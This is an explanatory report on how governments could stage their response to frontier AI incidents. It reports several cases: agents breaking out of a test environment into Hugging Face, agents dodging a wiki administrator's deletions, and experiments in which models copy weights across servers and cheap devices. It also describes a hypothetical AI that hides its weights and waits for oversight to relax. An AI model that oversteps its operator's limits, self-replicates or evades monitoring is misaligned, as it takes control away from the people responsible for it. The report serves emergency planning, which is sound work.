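# Staged government response to serious frontier AI incidents: containment, delay and mitigation

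## What a frontier AI incident is and what a staged response does

In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The number of agents comes from an outside investigation by the research organisation METR, as cited in Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

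A company can often stop an event of this kind by itself. Governments need a plan for when it cannot, and a staged response is one such plan. It sets one overriding aim at a time: to stop the incident at its source (containment), to slow it so that research and defences can catch up (delay), or to limit the harm from something responders can no longer stop (mitigation). Which aim is realistic depends largely on what has escaped control and who can still switch it off.

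### Models, weights and agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems people build on them. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, and given a task with many steps. Joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, as summarised by the law firm Reed Smith, describes each agent as having its own language model, tools, permissions, outside data sources and memory. Stopping the program may therefore not be enough for responders, because any passwords and access tokens the agent has picked up keep working, and other agents can use the notes it left behind.

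What a developer can do after an incident depends partly on how it released the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests, so they can monitor traffic, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download. These developers can take down the download page, but they can't recall existing copies, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. Much the same is true of a stolen copy of a privately held model.

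Cloud and computing providers have a role in the response because frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which developers often rent. The provider may not know what a customer's job is for, but it can stop the job. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the main US guide to handling cyber incidents, says a provider may notice malicious activity before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all of them. The guide recommends that contracts settle in advance whether the provider may deactivate a service immediately to contain an incident. It also warns that an attacker may compromise the provider itself. A provider cannot stop a small open-weight model that somebody runs on their own machines.

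### Control incidents, misuse incidents and near-misses

The United States has had an official definition of a control incident since 16 October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it as part of a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call it an "SI control incident" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

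Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The measures are those the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

This test does not depend on harm. An agent can cause a control incident by getting past an important control, even if it then does nothing further, but damage done within the limits its operator set does not count, however great. The limits can be implicit, so a trick can count as a breach even if the operator did not foresee it. The Vanguard USA reports that the joint text uses "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agents in the Hugging Face case were instructed to hack, but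 only the targets inside the test.

The agencies contrast their definition with the one for cybersecurity incidents in US law, which covers events that unlawfully endanger information or an information system, or that violate security policies. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates in an AI system. One event can be both, as in July, when the same event was a control incident at OpenAI and an intrusion at Hugging Face. Other control incidents need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that operates machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders without permission or makes unapproved payments.

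The same document defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A clear example would be a monitor shutting down an agent that has found a hole in its test environment but has not yet gone through it.

In a misuse incident, people use an AI system to cause serious harm, and the system may work exactly as they wish. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST proposed sorting AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, with AI "as the object", and harm from misuse or malfunction, with AI "as the subject". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to use the same division in the main US guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This puts misuse and control incidents in the same group, which is reasonable for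 writing standards, but a government would handle them rather differently. Police can look for the person behind a misuse incident, and the developer can close that person's account. A control incident has no such person behind it, and every other copy of the same model comes under suspicion.

### The agent that an attacker has manipulated

An attacker can make someone else's agent misbehave. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the model so that a secret cue triggers behaviour its operator does not want. Under the US definition, the resulting actions count as instructed because an adversary directed them, so they are not by themselves a control incident.

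The agencies sensibly draw the line there to single out cases in which the agent itself departed from its mandate, because such cases point to a fault in how the developer trained or supervised it. An attacker's involvement suggests a different cause, and security teams already have procedures for attackers.

But responders may not know which kind of case they have. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security products, made this objection in a sponsored article that Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays. When an incident begins, the investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, but usually no idea of the agent's intent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argued that, for the victim, the event is an intrusion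 whatever the cause. Both men have something to sell, but their point is still sound, because the first measures are nearly the same in either case. Participants in the NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach many services, and called for more attention to revoking its credentials. The October practices recommend shutdown and revocation for control incidents too.

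The cause matters more afterwards. If an attacker was responsible, the team has to close the attacker's way in and find out who else was attacked. If the agent acted without instructions, the developer has to examine similar agents, and perhaps pause them, before it restarts anything. A government that waited to learn the cause before acting would lose the hours when containment is easiest, even though it could investigate the cause later.

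### When an incident becomes an emergency

Unlike the terms so far, "emergency" indicates how much is at stake for a country. Planners ordinarily use it to mean a situation that threatens serious harm and that the organisations involved cannot manage with their normal powers and resources, so government has to coordinate the response or take it over. Most control incidents fall well short of that. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimated the true number at over 80. He wrote that about half reached an outside party. Lebanon24 also reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations.

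Loss of control, the case that worries emergency planners, is at the most severe end of the scale. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They argued for emergency protocols a year before the Hugging Face breach.

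### Containment, delay and mitigation

The names of the stages come from the UK government's *Coronavirus action plan*, published on 3 March 2020. Containment meant finding early cases, following up their contacts and keeping the disease from taking hold. Delay meant slowing the spread, lowering the peak and pushing it away from winter. Mitigation meant caring for the sick and keeping essential services going. A fourth strand, research, ran alongside the others. When the plan came out, the government was focusing on containment and research while already preparing for delay and mitigation. The terms can be useful whether or not the plan worked.

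Carried over to frontier AI, the stages look like this.

| Stage | Aim | What it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stop the incident at its source and remove what has escaped | Knowledge of where the copies, credentials and accounts are, and people with the authority and the means to shut them off in time | New copies or hijacked accounts appear faster than responders remove them, or a copy is in the hands of someone beyond reach |
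| Delay | Slow the spread or arrival of the hazard so that research and defences can catch up | Something to slow it by, such as control over computing power or access, and a defence that the extra time can bring closer | The hazard comes on at its old pace, or the time runs out with the defence no nearer |
| Mitigation | Limit the harm from a hazard that responders can no longer contain | Knowledge of who is exposed, and spare capacity in the services that protect and repair | Damage outruns repair, and essential services begin to stop |

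The hard part of the first row is acting "in time", because the response window can be very short. This window is the time between detecting an incident and the point at which responders can no longer contain it. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous after thousands of people have downloaded it, the window may have closed before anybody noticed a problem. A government would then have to start with delay or mitigation.

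Delay is the easiest stage to overrate. In the pandemic plan, it spread cases out so that hospitals could cope, and it allowed time to test drugs and begin work on vaccines. Because of this second benefit, the UK government noted a "strong dependency" between the parts of its approach. Restrictions on a model that is good at finding software flaws have a similar dependency, because the extra months do little good unless somebody uses them to fix the flaws.

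Stages can also share measures. The UK planners pointed out that isolating early cases, a containment measure, would slow the epidemic even if containment failed. Revoking an agent's stolen credentials may likewise slow its spread, if the agent keeps running but can reach fewer systems. The result that officials expect from a measure changes from one stage to the next, and so does the point at which they should stop using it. The UK government expected to put less effort into intensive contact tracing once the disease was established, because tracing might by then have lost its effect and the staff would be more useful elsewhere.

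### Strategy and work

Security teams already follow a cybersecurity cycle, which the October 2026 practices list as prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These steps are the work people do to carry out the strategy that the three stages (contain, delay and mitigate) describe, so the steps do not correspond to particular stages.

A team goes through the whole cycle at every stage. During containment, detection means looking for further copies of whatever escaped, and recovery means checking that the controls hold before the developer restarts its agents. During mitigation, detection may mean finding out which hospitals have lost their records, and recovery means getting the records back.

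The word "containment" causes most of the confusion because it appears in both vocabularies. The 2012 edition of the US guide had a phase called "containment, eradication and recovery", and Nelson and colleagues still list containing an incident among the tasks of a response. Containment in this sense is a specific task, such as cutting an infected server off from the network. A hospital can do that even after the government has given up on containing the hazard nationally and moved to mitigation.

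The incident response cycle was designed for single organisations, not for national strategy, and NIST has already had to redesign it once. Nelson and colleagues write that when the 2012 edition appeared, incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two, so a separate team could work through the cycle and draw its lessons at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work over six continuous functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and has organisations share lessons as they learn them. AI may force another redesign. According to NIST's workshop report, as quoted by MeriTalk, conventional cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI incidents, and participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could move faster than people can react.

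### Stages and severity levels

A severity level describes how bad an incident is, while a stage describes what the response is trying to achieve. Emergency plans need both, and a single scale from green to red tends to blur them. The UK plan kept them separate. It was designed to use the same phases for a mild pandemic like that of 2009, to which it attributed 457 deaths in the UK, and for one like that of 1918, to which it attributed 200,000.

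The damage an AI incident has already done doesn't determine how urgently it needs containment. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a software company that serves automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the whole production database along with its backups. For the company, this was about as severe as an incident gets. But nothing had escaped or was spreading, so there was nothing to contain or delay, only damage to repair. Now suppose that an agent copies a frontier model's weights to an unknown server and then does nothing. A scale that counted only damage would rank this event near the bottom, because nobody has been harmed. It would still call for immediate containment, even at considerable expense, because the response window may close long before the first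 damage appears.

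## Classifying the incident by its hazard and how it spreads

In the first hours of an incident, officials will probably not know its cause, and they can't reliably predict what comes next from the damage so far. But they can often find out what is spreading, which narrows the choice of response. Containment is possible if an agent is running on its developer's own servers, because the developer can cut it off, but not if ten thousand people have already read a set of instructions.

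Most incidents a government is likely to face involve five kinds of hazard: running AI agents, copies of model weights, written methods of misuse, software flaws that attackers exploit, and physical hazards such as a pathogen made with AI help. They differ in what carries them, how fast they spread, who can see them, whether anyone can recall them and whether they adapt to the response. One incident can combine several. If an agent breaks into a server and copies its own weights there, responders face a running agent, a copied file and an exploited flaw.

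### Running agents and copied weights

An agent spreads using accounts, passwords and rented computing power, and how fast it can multiply depends on whether it has to copy its model too. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a series of replication tests, explains that an agent built on a closed model copies only its software and settings, and every copy keeps sending requests to the developer's servers. An agent built on an open-weight model must also move the weights and start them up on new hardware. Closed-model agents can therefore multiply much faster, but all the copies depend on one company, which can refuse their requests. The developer must first distinguish those requests from ordinary customers' requests, which may be hard if the agents use stolen accounts. Copies that carry their own weights don't depend on a developer's servers, so nobody can recall them.

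Developers and cloud providers have the best view of running agents, while a victim may see only their effects. In the spring of 2026, the administrator of DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, saw only the effects. According to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), agents left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. The pages looked like spam, and the administrator began deleting them. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that because the deletions went in alphabetical order, the agents began giving pages names that started with "ZZZ". The researchers who found the site attributed the agents to OpenAI based on account names and server records, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when the story broke in September.

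A model's weights can be transferred like any other large file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model of about 119 gigabytes for much of its testing, which would take roughly 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. A cloud provider might notice the transfer, although its customers move files of this size all the time. Once the copy is on a private disk, only the disk's owner can see it.

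*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent which copies its own weights reproduces without evolving, because the copy is perfect. This makes weights easier to recognise than a virus, since a scan for the file's digital fingerprint would find every exact copy until somebody retrained or compressed the model. The agent running on the weights can still change its methods. In the tests by Air and colleagues, agents moved the weights in four different ways and set up each copy with different folders and start-up scripts, so defenders could not have relied on one pattern.

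### Methods, software flaws and pathogens

A written method of misuse can be a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards or a set of steps for making a weapon. People spread it through posts, private messages and memory, and it can reach a large audience within hours. Moderators and police can see it while it is public, but mostly can't once it moves into private groups. Taking down the original doesn't remove the copies and may draw attention to them. The text changes only if readers improve it, which they may well do if the authorities block the first version. However, if the method works only with a hosted model, the developer can make it useless by blocking the requests, even though people still have the text.

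A software flaw is already present wherever the software runs, so only the knowledge of how to exploit it, or a program that does so, has to spread. Even worms without AI have spread across the internet in minutes. Security companies and the software's maker usually see the attacks first. They can't recall the exploit, but a patch removes the flaw on each machine whose owner installs it. Attackers adapt, sometimes by studying the patch to learn what it fixes. An ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws it was written for and stops spreading when it runs out of machines that have them, whereas an AI agent may look for other flaws.

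A pathogen spreads through people, animals, air or contaminated goods. Infected people may pass it on for days before anyone falls ill enough to see a doctor, so hospitals and public health laboratories learn of the outbreak late, and AI companies may not learn of it at all. Nobody can recall the pathogen, and it adapts through mutation and selection, without any plan. The outbreak needs a public health response, and it makes little difference to hospitals that a model helped someone make the pathogen. Investigators must separately find out who used the model and whether anyone else has obtained the written method it provided.

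### How long responders have

For hazards that multiply, a planner can make a first estimate with two short formulas. Suppose that *N* copies exist when responders detect the incident, that the number doubles every *d* hours, and that *K* is the largest number responders could still clear. After *t* hours there are *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) copies. Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives

response window = *d* × log2(*K*/*N*)

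where log2 counts the doublings needed to get from *N* to *K*. Going from 10 copies to 10,240 takes 10 doublings. If the number doubles every 6 hours, responders have 60 hours, and if it doubles every 24 hours they have 10 days. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

Under the formula, doubling the response team's capacity from 10,240 copies to 20,480 adds only one doubling time, which is 6 hours in the fast case. Slowing the spread so that the number doubles every 12 hours instead of 6 adds 60 hours. Late detection leaves less time to respond because *N* has grown in the meantime. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A hazard that starts as one copy and doubles daily will have reached 1,024 copies by then, and a team able to clear 10,240 would have a little over three days left.

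The other formula shows whether the response is winning:

reproduction number = copies made per copy per day × days before removal

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each copy makes half a new copy per day and survives for three days. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the population grows. If responders find and remove copies after a day and a half, it is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the population shrinks. The break-even point at this rate of copying is two days, so a response team can aim to remove copies sooner than that. A planner needs both formulas because the reproduction number doesn't measure speed. At 1.5, each generation could take an hour or a month.

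A similar calculation applies to DSEwiki. Gulf News gives the researchers' estimate that, over five days, the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents made about 400, so the backlog would have grown by about 300 pages a day. The agents were running on computers elsewhere, so even much faster deletion would not have stopped them from making more pages. Before applying either formula, responders should check that they are counting whatever does the copying, which in this case was the agents rather than the pages.

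Both formulas assume steady, even spread, which is often wrong. A few copies may cause most of the spread. If 95 out of 100 copies produce no new copies and the other five produce 30 each, the reproduction number is still 1.5, but finding those five matters far more than clearing the rest. Some copies may be hidden. If responders see only one in eight, the 10 copies in the example are really 80, and the 60-hour window is really 42 hours. The formulas can also overestimate spread, because growth slows when suitable machines run out.

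The reproduction number is least reliable when an AI can wait. If the AI stops copying itself when it detects a response, the number will be close to zero, and officials may conclude that the response has worked. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. Nobody has seen this happen, but a low reproduction number is weak evidence that the hazard is gone if the AI could be hiding.

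### What tests of self-replication have measured

Researchers have begun to measure some of the quantities needed to replace invented values of *d* with real ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision.

Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, ran the most detailed published test. They told an agent to break into a server, find login details, copy over a model with its supporting software, and start it. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

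| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, smaller) | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% at installing someone else's model. It could not have copied itself, because its weights stay on its developer's servers. The trend may matter more than the level, since Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, scored 6%. Which column to use depends on the incident. The higher figures fit misuse better because a criminal would first remove an open-weight model's refusals, but refusals could still slow an agent that acts without instructions.

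Air and colleagues also let the smaller Qwen model run in a chain. From a single prompt, without further human help, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Using one hour as the doubling time in the window formula assumes that every attempt succeeds. If each copy made one attempt per hour and a third of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every two and a half hours. At the 6% success rate that the larger Qwen model achieved on the third hop of a separate chain, doubling would take about twelve hours. These figures are again only illustrations, and they assume an endless supply of easy targets.

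Real networks offer fewer easy targets than the experiment did. Each server in the experiment had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. They think that finding powerful, reachable and vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test this. Nobody tried to find and remove the copies either, so the experiment does not measure how long a copy runs before removal, which is one of the two quantities that determine the reproduction number.

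*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes experiments on cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens instead of powerful servers. A model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights file) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach its level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think the number of copies of such a replicator might double over a period of days.

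The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers ran that sequence on a simplified network, removed some security steps, and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that 15 Android TV boxes together could run a relatively large model, though slowly. It also mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that Cybernews reported on in 2025. Criminals can evidently already take over cheap devices in great numbers, which gives some support to the view in Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that the threat is less novel than it seems. A hijacked network that can work out for itself how to get into an unfamiliar device would be new.

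A third group, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, has built a prototype worm that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. The work shows that somebody can build a self-sustaining AI virus, at least as a prototype. Jack Clark goes further in his newsletter *Import AI*, where he summarises the work and presents it as proof that such viruses have arrived.

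There is less evidence on whether agents would copy themselves unprompted than on whether they can. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* reports that over half of the models tried to replicate under pressure. But in one version of its tests, the task description told the agent to keep a service alive by creating a new deployment before the old one disappeared, which comes close to asking for the behaviour. On present evidence, a planner should probably expect a person to release the first serious replicator on purpose.

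### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

The classification so far sorts incidents by what is spreading. Gruetzemacher sorts them by how hard it is to regain control and why people lost it. He adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition limits his scheme to catastrophes and excludes nearly every incident in 2026.

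The top level of the taxonomy separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. A government needs a response plan only for the extremely costly cases. It has to reduce the number of impossible ones in advance, for example by giving power stations physical shut-offs that no software can override. The distinction helps a government decide where to invest, but it doesn't help in the first hours of an incident, because nobody will know that control is impossible to regain, and responders would try anyway.

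The extremely costly cases then divide by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. A House of Lords Library briefing similarly distinguishes active from passive loss of control, and notes that people might deliberately build a system to be hard to control.

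Last come three severity classes, with different measures for each cause.

| Class | When it applies | Measures in adversarial cases | Measures in accidental cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident does not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI tools against the rogue system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that a person must approve |
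| 1 | It justifies such restrictions | Segmenting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | It justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

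These classes are somewhat circular. An incident belongs to Class 1 if it merits Class 1 measures, so officials can't use the class to decide which measures an incident merits. Gruetzemacher does suggest a threshold, which is about as much damage as the measures themselves would do. But he writes of damage that has already exceeded this threshold, and a hazard that doubles every day may do as much harm on the last day as on all the earlier days together. It would be safer to compare the damage a measure would do with the harm officials expect if they don't take it.

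### Circuit breakers or escalation

Gruetzemacher's main practical claim is that circuit breakers suit accidental incidents and escalation suits adversarial ones. A circuit breaker, like an automatic halt on a stock exchange, trips at a set limit and is easy to reset. In escalation, officials impose progressively harsher measures, each requiring higher authority, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The reasoning is that an accidental spiral loses force once the connections feeding it are broken, whereas an adversary works against the response. An adversary could also wait for the reset, or learn the limit and stay below it.

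This is right about resetting but less convincing about the first move. Gruetzemacher's adversarial scenarios include a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. This seems to be the best moment for an automatic cut-off, but a ladder that starts with closer monitoring and goes up through several layers of authorisation could use up the whole window. An automatic cut-off also fits poorly with one of his accidental scenarios, "slow capture", in which institutions come to rely on AI over years and lose the skills to manage without it. No limit is suddenly crossed that could trip a breaker, and cutting off the AI would stop services that people no longer know how to run themselves.

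The bigger difficulty is that officials may not know the cause, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not cover how to identify it when an incident is detected. The cause can also stay in dispute long afterwards. Khaleej Times describes an argument over the Hugging Face break-in that was still going on in September, some seven weeks after the event. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a swarm attack by agent "civilisations", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it an avoidable failure of security and governance. An agent's behaviour doesn't establish the cause either. The DSEwiki agents dodged the administrator's deletions, which looks adversarial, but they may only have been trying to keep their test answers online. If a person deliberately released a replicating agent, the AI would be following instructions, and the case would be adversarial only because of that person.

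As with manipulated agents, the cause of the incident matters less for choosing the first measure than for deciding when to lift it. Responders can choose the measure by how fast the hazard is and how much disruption the measure would cause. If the hazard is fast and the measure can be reversed with little disruption, such as suspending a group of accounts or stopping the jobs in one data centre, an automatic breaker makes sense whatever the cause. If the measure would itself do great harm, a person should authorise it even if the incident is accidental. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point when he says that breakers generally don't suit Class 2, because a false alarm would be so destructive.

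Officials who mistake an accident for an attack will keep restrictions in place too long before the reset, which costs money and may do other harm. The opposite mistake would free an adversary that has learned about the response. While the cause is unknown, officials should assume they face an adversary and neutralise the threat before the reset, for as long as the country can bear the restrictions. Keeping a few accounts suspended is easy, but restricting a national network for long is very hard, so investigators have to establish the cause sooner when the measure is larger.

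### From type of spread to leading stage

The choice of stage depends mostly on whether the hazard can be recalled and how fast it spreads, while the cause affects how officials should carry out that stage. The table gives a starting point for each type of spread. If an incident combines several types, each may need its own leading stage.

| What is spreading | Stage that should lead | Why, and what would change the choice |
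|---|---|---|
| Agents that depend on a hosted model | Containment | The developer can cut off every copy it can identify. Agents that obtain their own weights need a different response |
| Stolen weights in a few known places | Containment | Responders may still be able to seize or delete every copy. Publication ends this |
| Weights that many people have downloaded | Delay | Nobody can recall them, but large models still need computing power that governments can restrict. If the model runs on ordinary computers, mitigation should lead |
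| Agents that carry their own weights from machine to machine | Containment, then delay | Containment can work if responders bring the reproduction number below 1 before the response window closes |
| A written method of misuse | Delay | Blocking requests to hosted models, or controlling scarce materials, buys time. If the method needs neither, mitigation should lead |
| An exploited software flaw | Delay | Owners need time to install a patch. Those whom attackers have already reached need mitigation at once |
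| A pathogen | Containment, then delay | Isolation and contact tracing can stop a small outbreak. Wider spread calls for slowing it while treatments and vaccines catch up |
| Not yet known | Containment | Isolating the affected systems is usually reversible, and waiting uses up the response window |

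## Which measures carry over from other emergencies

Governments have handled few frontier AI incidents but many other emergencies, so planners borrow measures from those. The three stages come from a pandemic plan, circuit breakers come from stock exchanges, and security teams were disconnecting infected computers long before AI agents existed. Borrowing saves time, but a measure can fail in a new setting, often because it relied on a condition that people in the old setting took for granted.

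A planner can check for this by identifying the condition that makes the measure work in its original setting, then asking whether the AI hazard meets it. Carmakers, for example, can recall a model with faulty brakes because each car has a registered owner, who generally wants the brakes fixed. Withdrawing a hosted AI model is easier still, since the developer holds every copy. An open-weight model doesn't meet the condition, because nobody keeps a register of the copies and some people who have one would rather keep it. Often a hazard partly meets the condition, and the planner can then see what to add to the measure.

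### Pandemics

The UK government adapted its coronavirus plan of 3 March 2020 from its plans for pandemic influenza, on the grounds that both diseases are respiratory, though it acknowledged that they differed in important ways. One immediately important difference was that the new virus had no vaccine or proven antiviral, as the plan noted, whereas doctors already had antiviral drugs for influenza and manufacturers had an established way of making vaccines against it.

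The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, covered only influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. According to the chair's statement on the report, nobody had ever properly tested the strategy. Planners had also neglected containment, so the UK had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could scale up for a major outbreak.

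The 2020 plan was also vague about when to move from containment to delay. The chief medical officers were to advise on this, taking into account how far transmission had become sustained and whether measures had failed in other countries, but the plan set no figure for either. The government moved to delay on 12 March, the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The UK then had 590 recorded cases and ten deaths, according to The Week's *Contain, delay, research, mitigate*. By the next day, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

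Containment had already failed by the time the government gave it up. Scientific advisers had not recommended a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that they also held back because Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this "the wrong approach".

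Voluntary restrictions followed on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* cites modelling which estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or about 23,000. The BBC points out that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic. Hallett also found that if the milder measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. This finding may be more useful to planners, because it means that waiting for certainty can commit a government to its harshest measure.

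The UK's decision depended on knowing how far the virus had spread, which nobody knew because there was so little testing. An AI plan that waited for a certain number of confirmed copies would have the same weakness. One remedy is to treat the lack of an estimate as a trigger. For instance, officials could start preparing for the delay stage if responders still can't say roughly how many copies exist after six hours.

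Individual measures also need to be checked for whether they carry over. Quarantine works because an infected person is in only one place at a time and usually stops being infectious within weeks. An AI agent on an isolated server may already be running somewhere else, and a copy of its weights is as dangerous after a year in isolation as on the first day, so responders have to secure the evidence and then delete the copy. In other ways, servers are easier to isolate than people. An administrator can disconnect a thousand of them at once without relying on the public to comply, although customers who share those servers lose their service.

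Contact tracing works if tracers reach an infected person's contacts before those contacts infect others. Tracing an AI agent is easier in one respect, because computer logs can record every connection and every use of a password, whereas people forget whom they met. But an agent can spread much faster than a disease. In the Palisade tests described earlier, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour and a team takes four hours to trace one link in the chain. By the time it has finished, one copy has become 16. The team would have to either automate the tracing or cancel whole groups of credentials without first finding out which ones the agent had used.

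A vaccine protects people before they meet the virus, as long as the virus keeps the features that the immune system has learned to recognise. A patch also protects machines in advance, and its maker can copy it to millions of them at almost no cost, but it works only while the attacker relies on the flaw it fixes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected machine would infect three others if none had the patch. Once 80% of machines have it, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. But if an agent can find another way into half of the patched machines, it can infect 60% of all machines (the unpatched 20% plus half of the other 80%). The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the outbreak grows.

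### Computer worms

Two outbreaks in 2017 illustrate both halves of that calculation. The first, WannaCry, began on 12 May. It was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it carried ransomware, which encrypts files and demands money for the key. Each infected machine searched for others whose Windows file-sharing service was open to the network, and the worm copied itself onto them through a flaw in that service. The US National Security Agency had developed the method of attack, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England.

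Registering a domain name slowed the worm. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed the name in the code that same afternoon, saw that nobody owned it and registered it for about $11. He wanted to count the infections and did not know that this would stop new copies from spreading. Whoever wrote the worm probably added the check to detect researchers' test environments, some of which answer every request.

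The worm could be stopped only because every copy checked for a stop signal that an outsider could send. Planners can't count on an attacker to provide one. Even then, the signal didn't restore files the worm had already encrypted, and it didn't work on networks whose machines couldn't directly reach the domain used as the signal. Within days other people had released versions that checked a different domain. In August 2018 a variant halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

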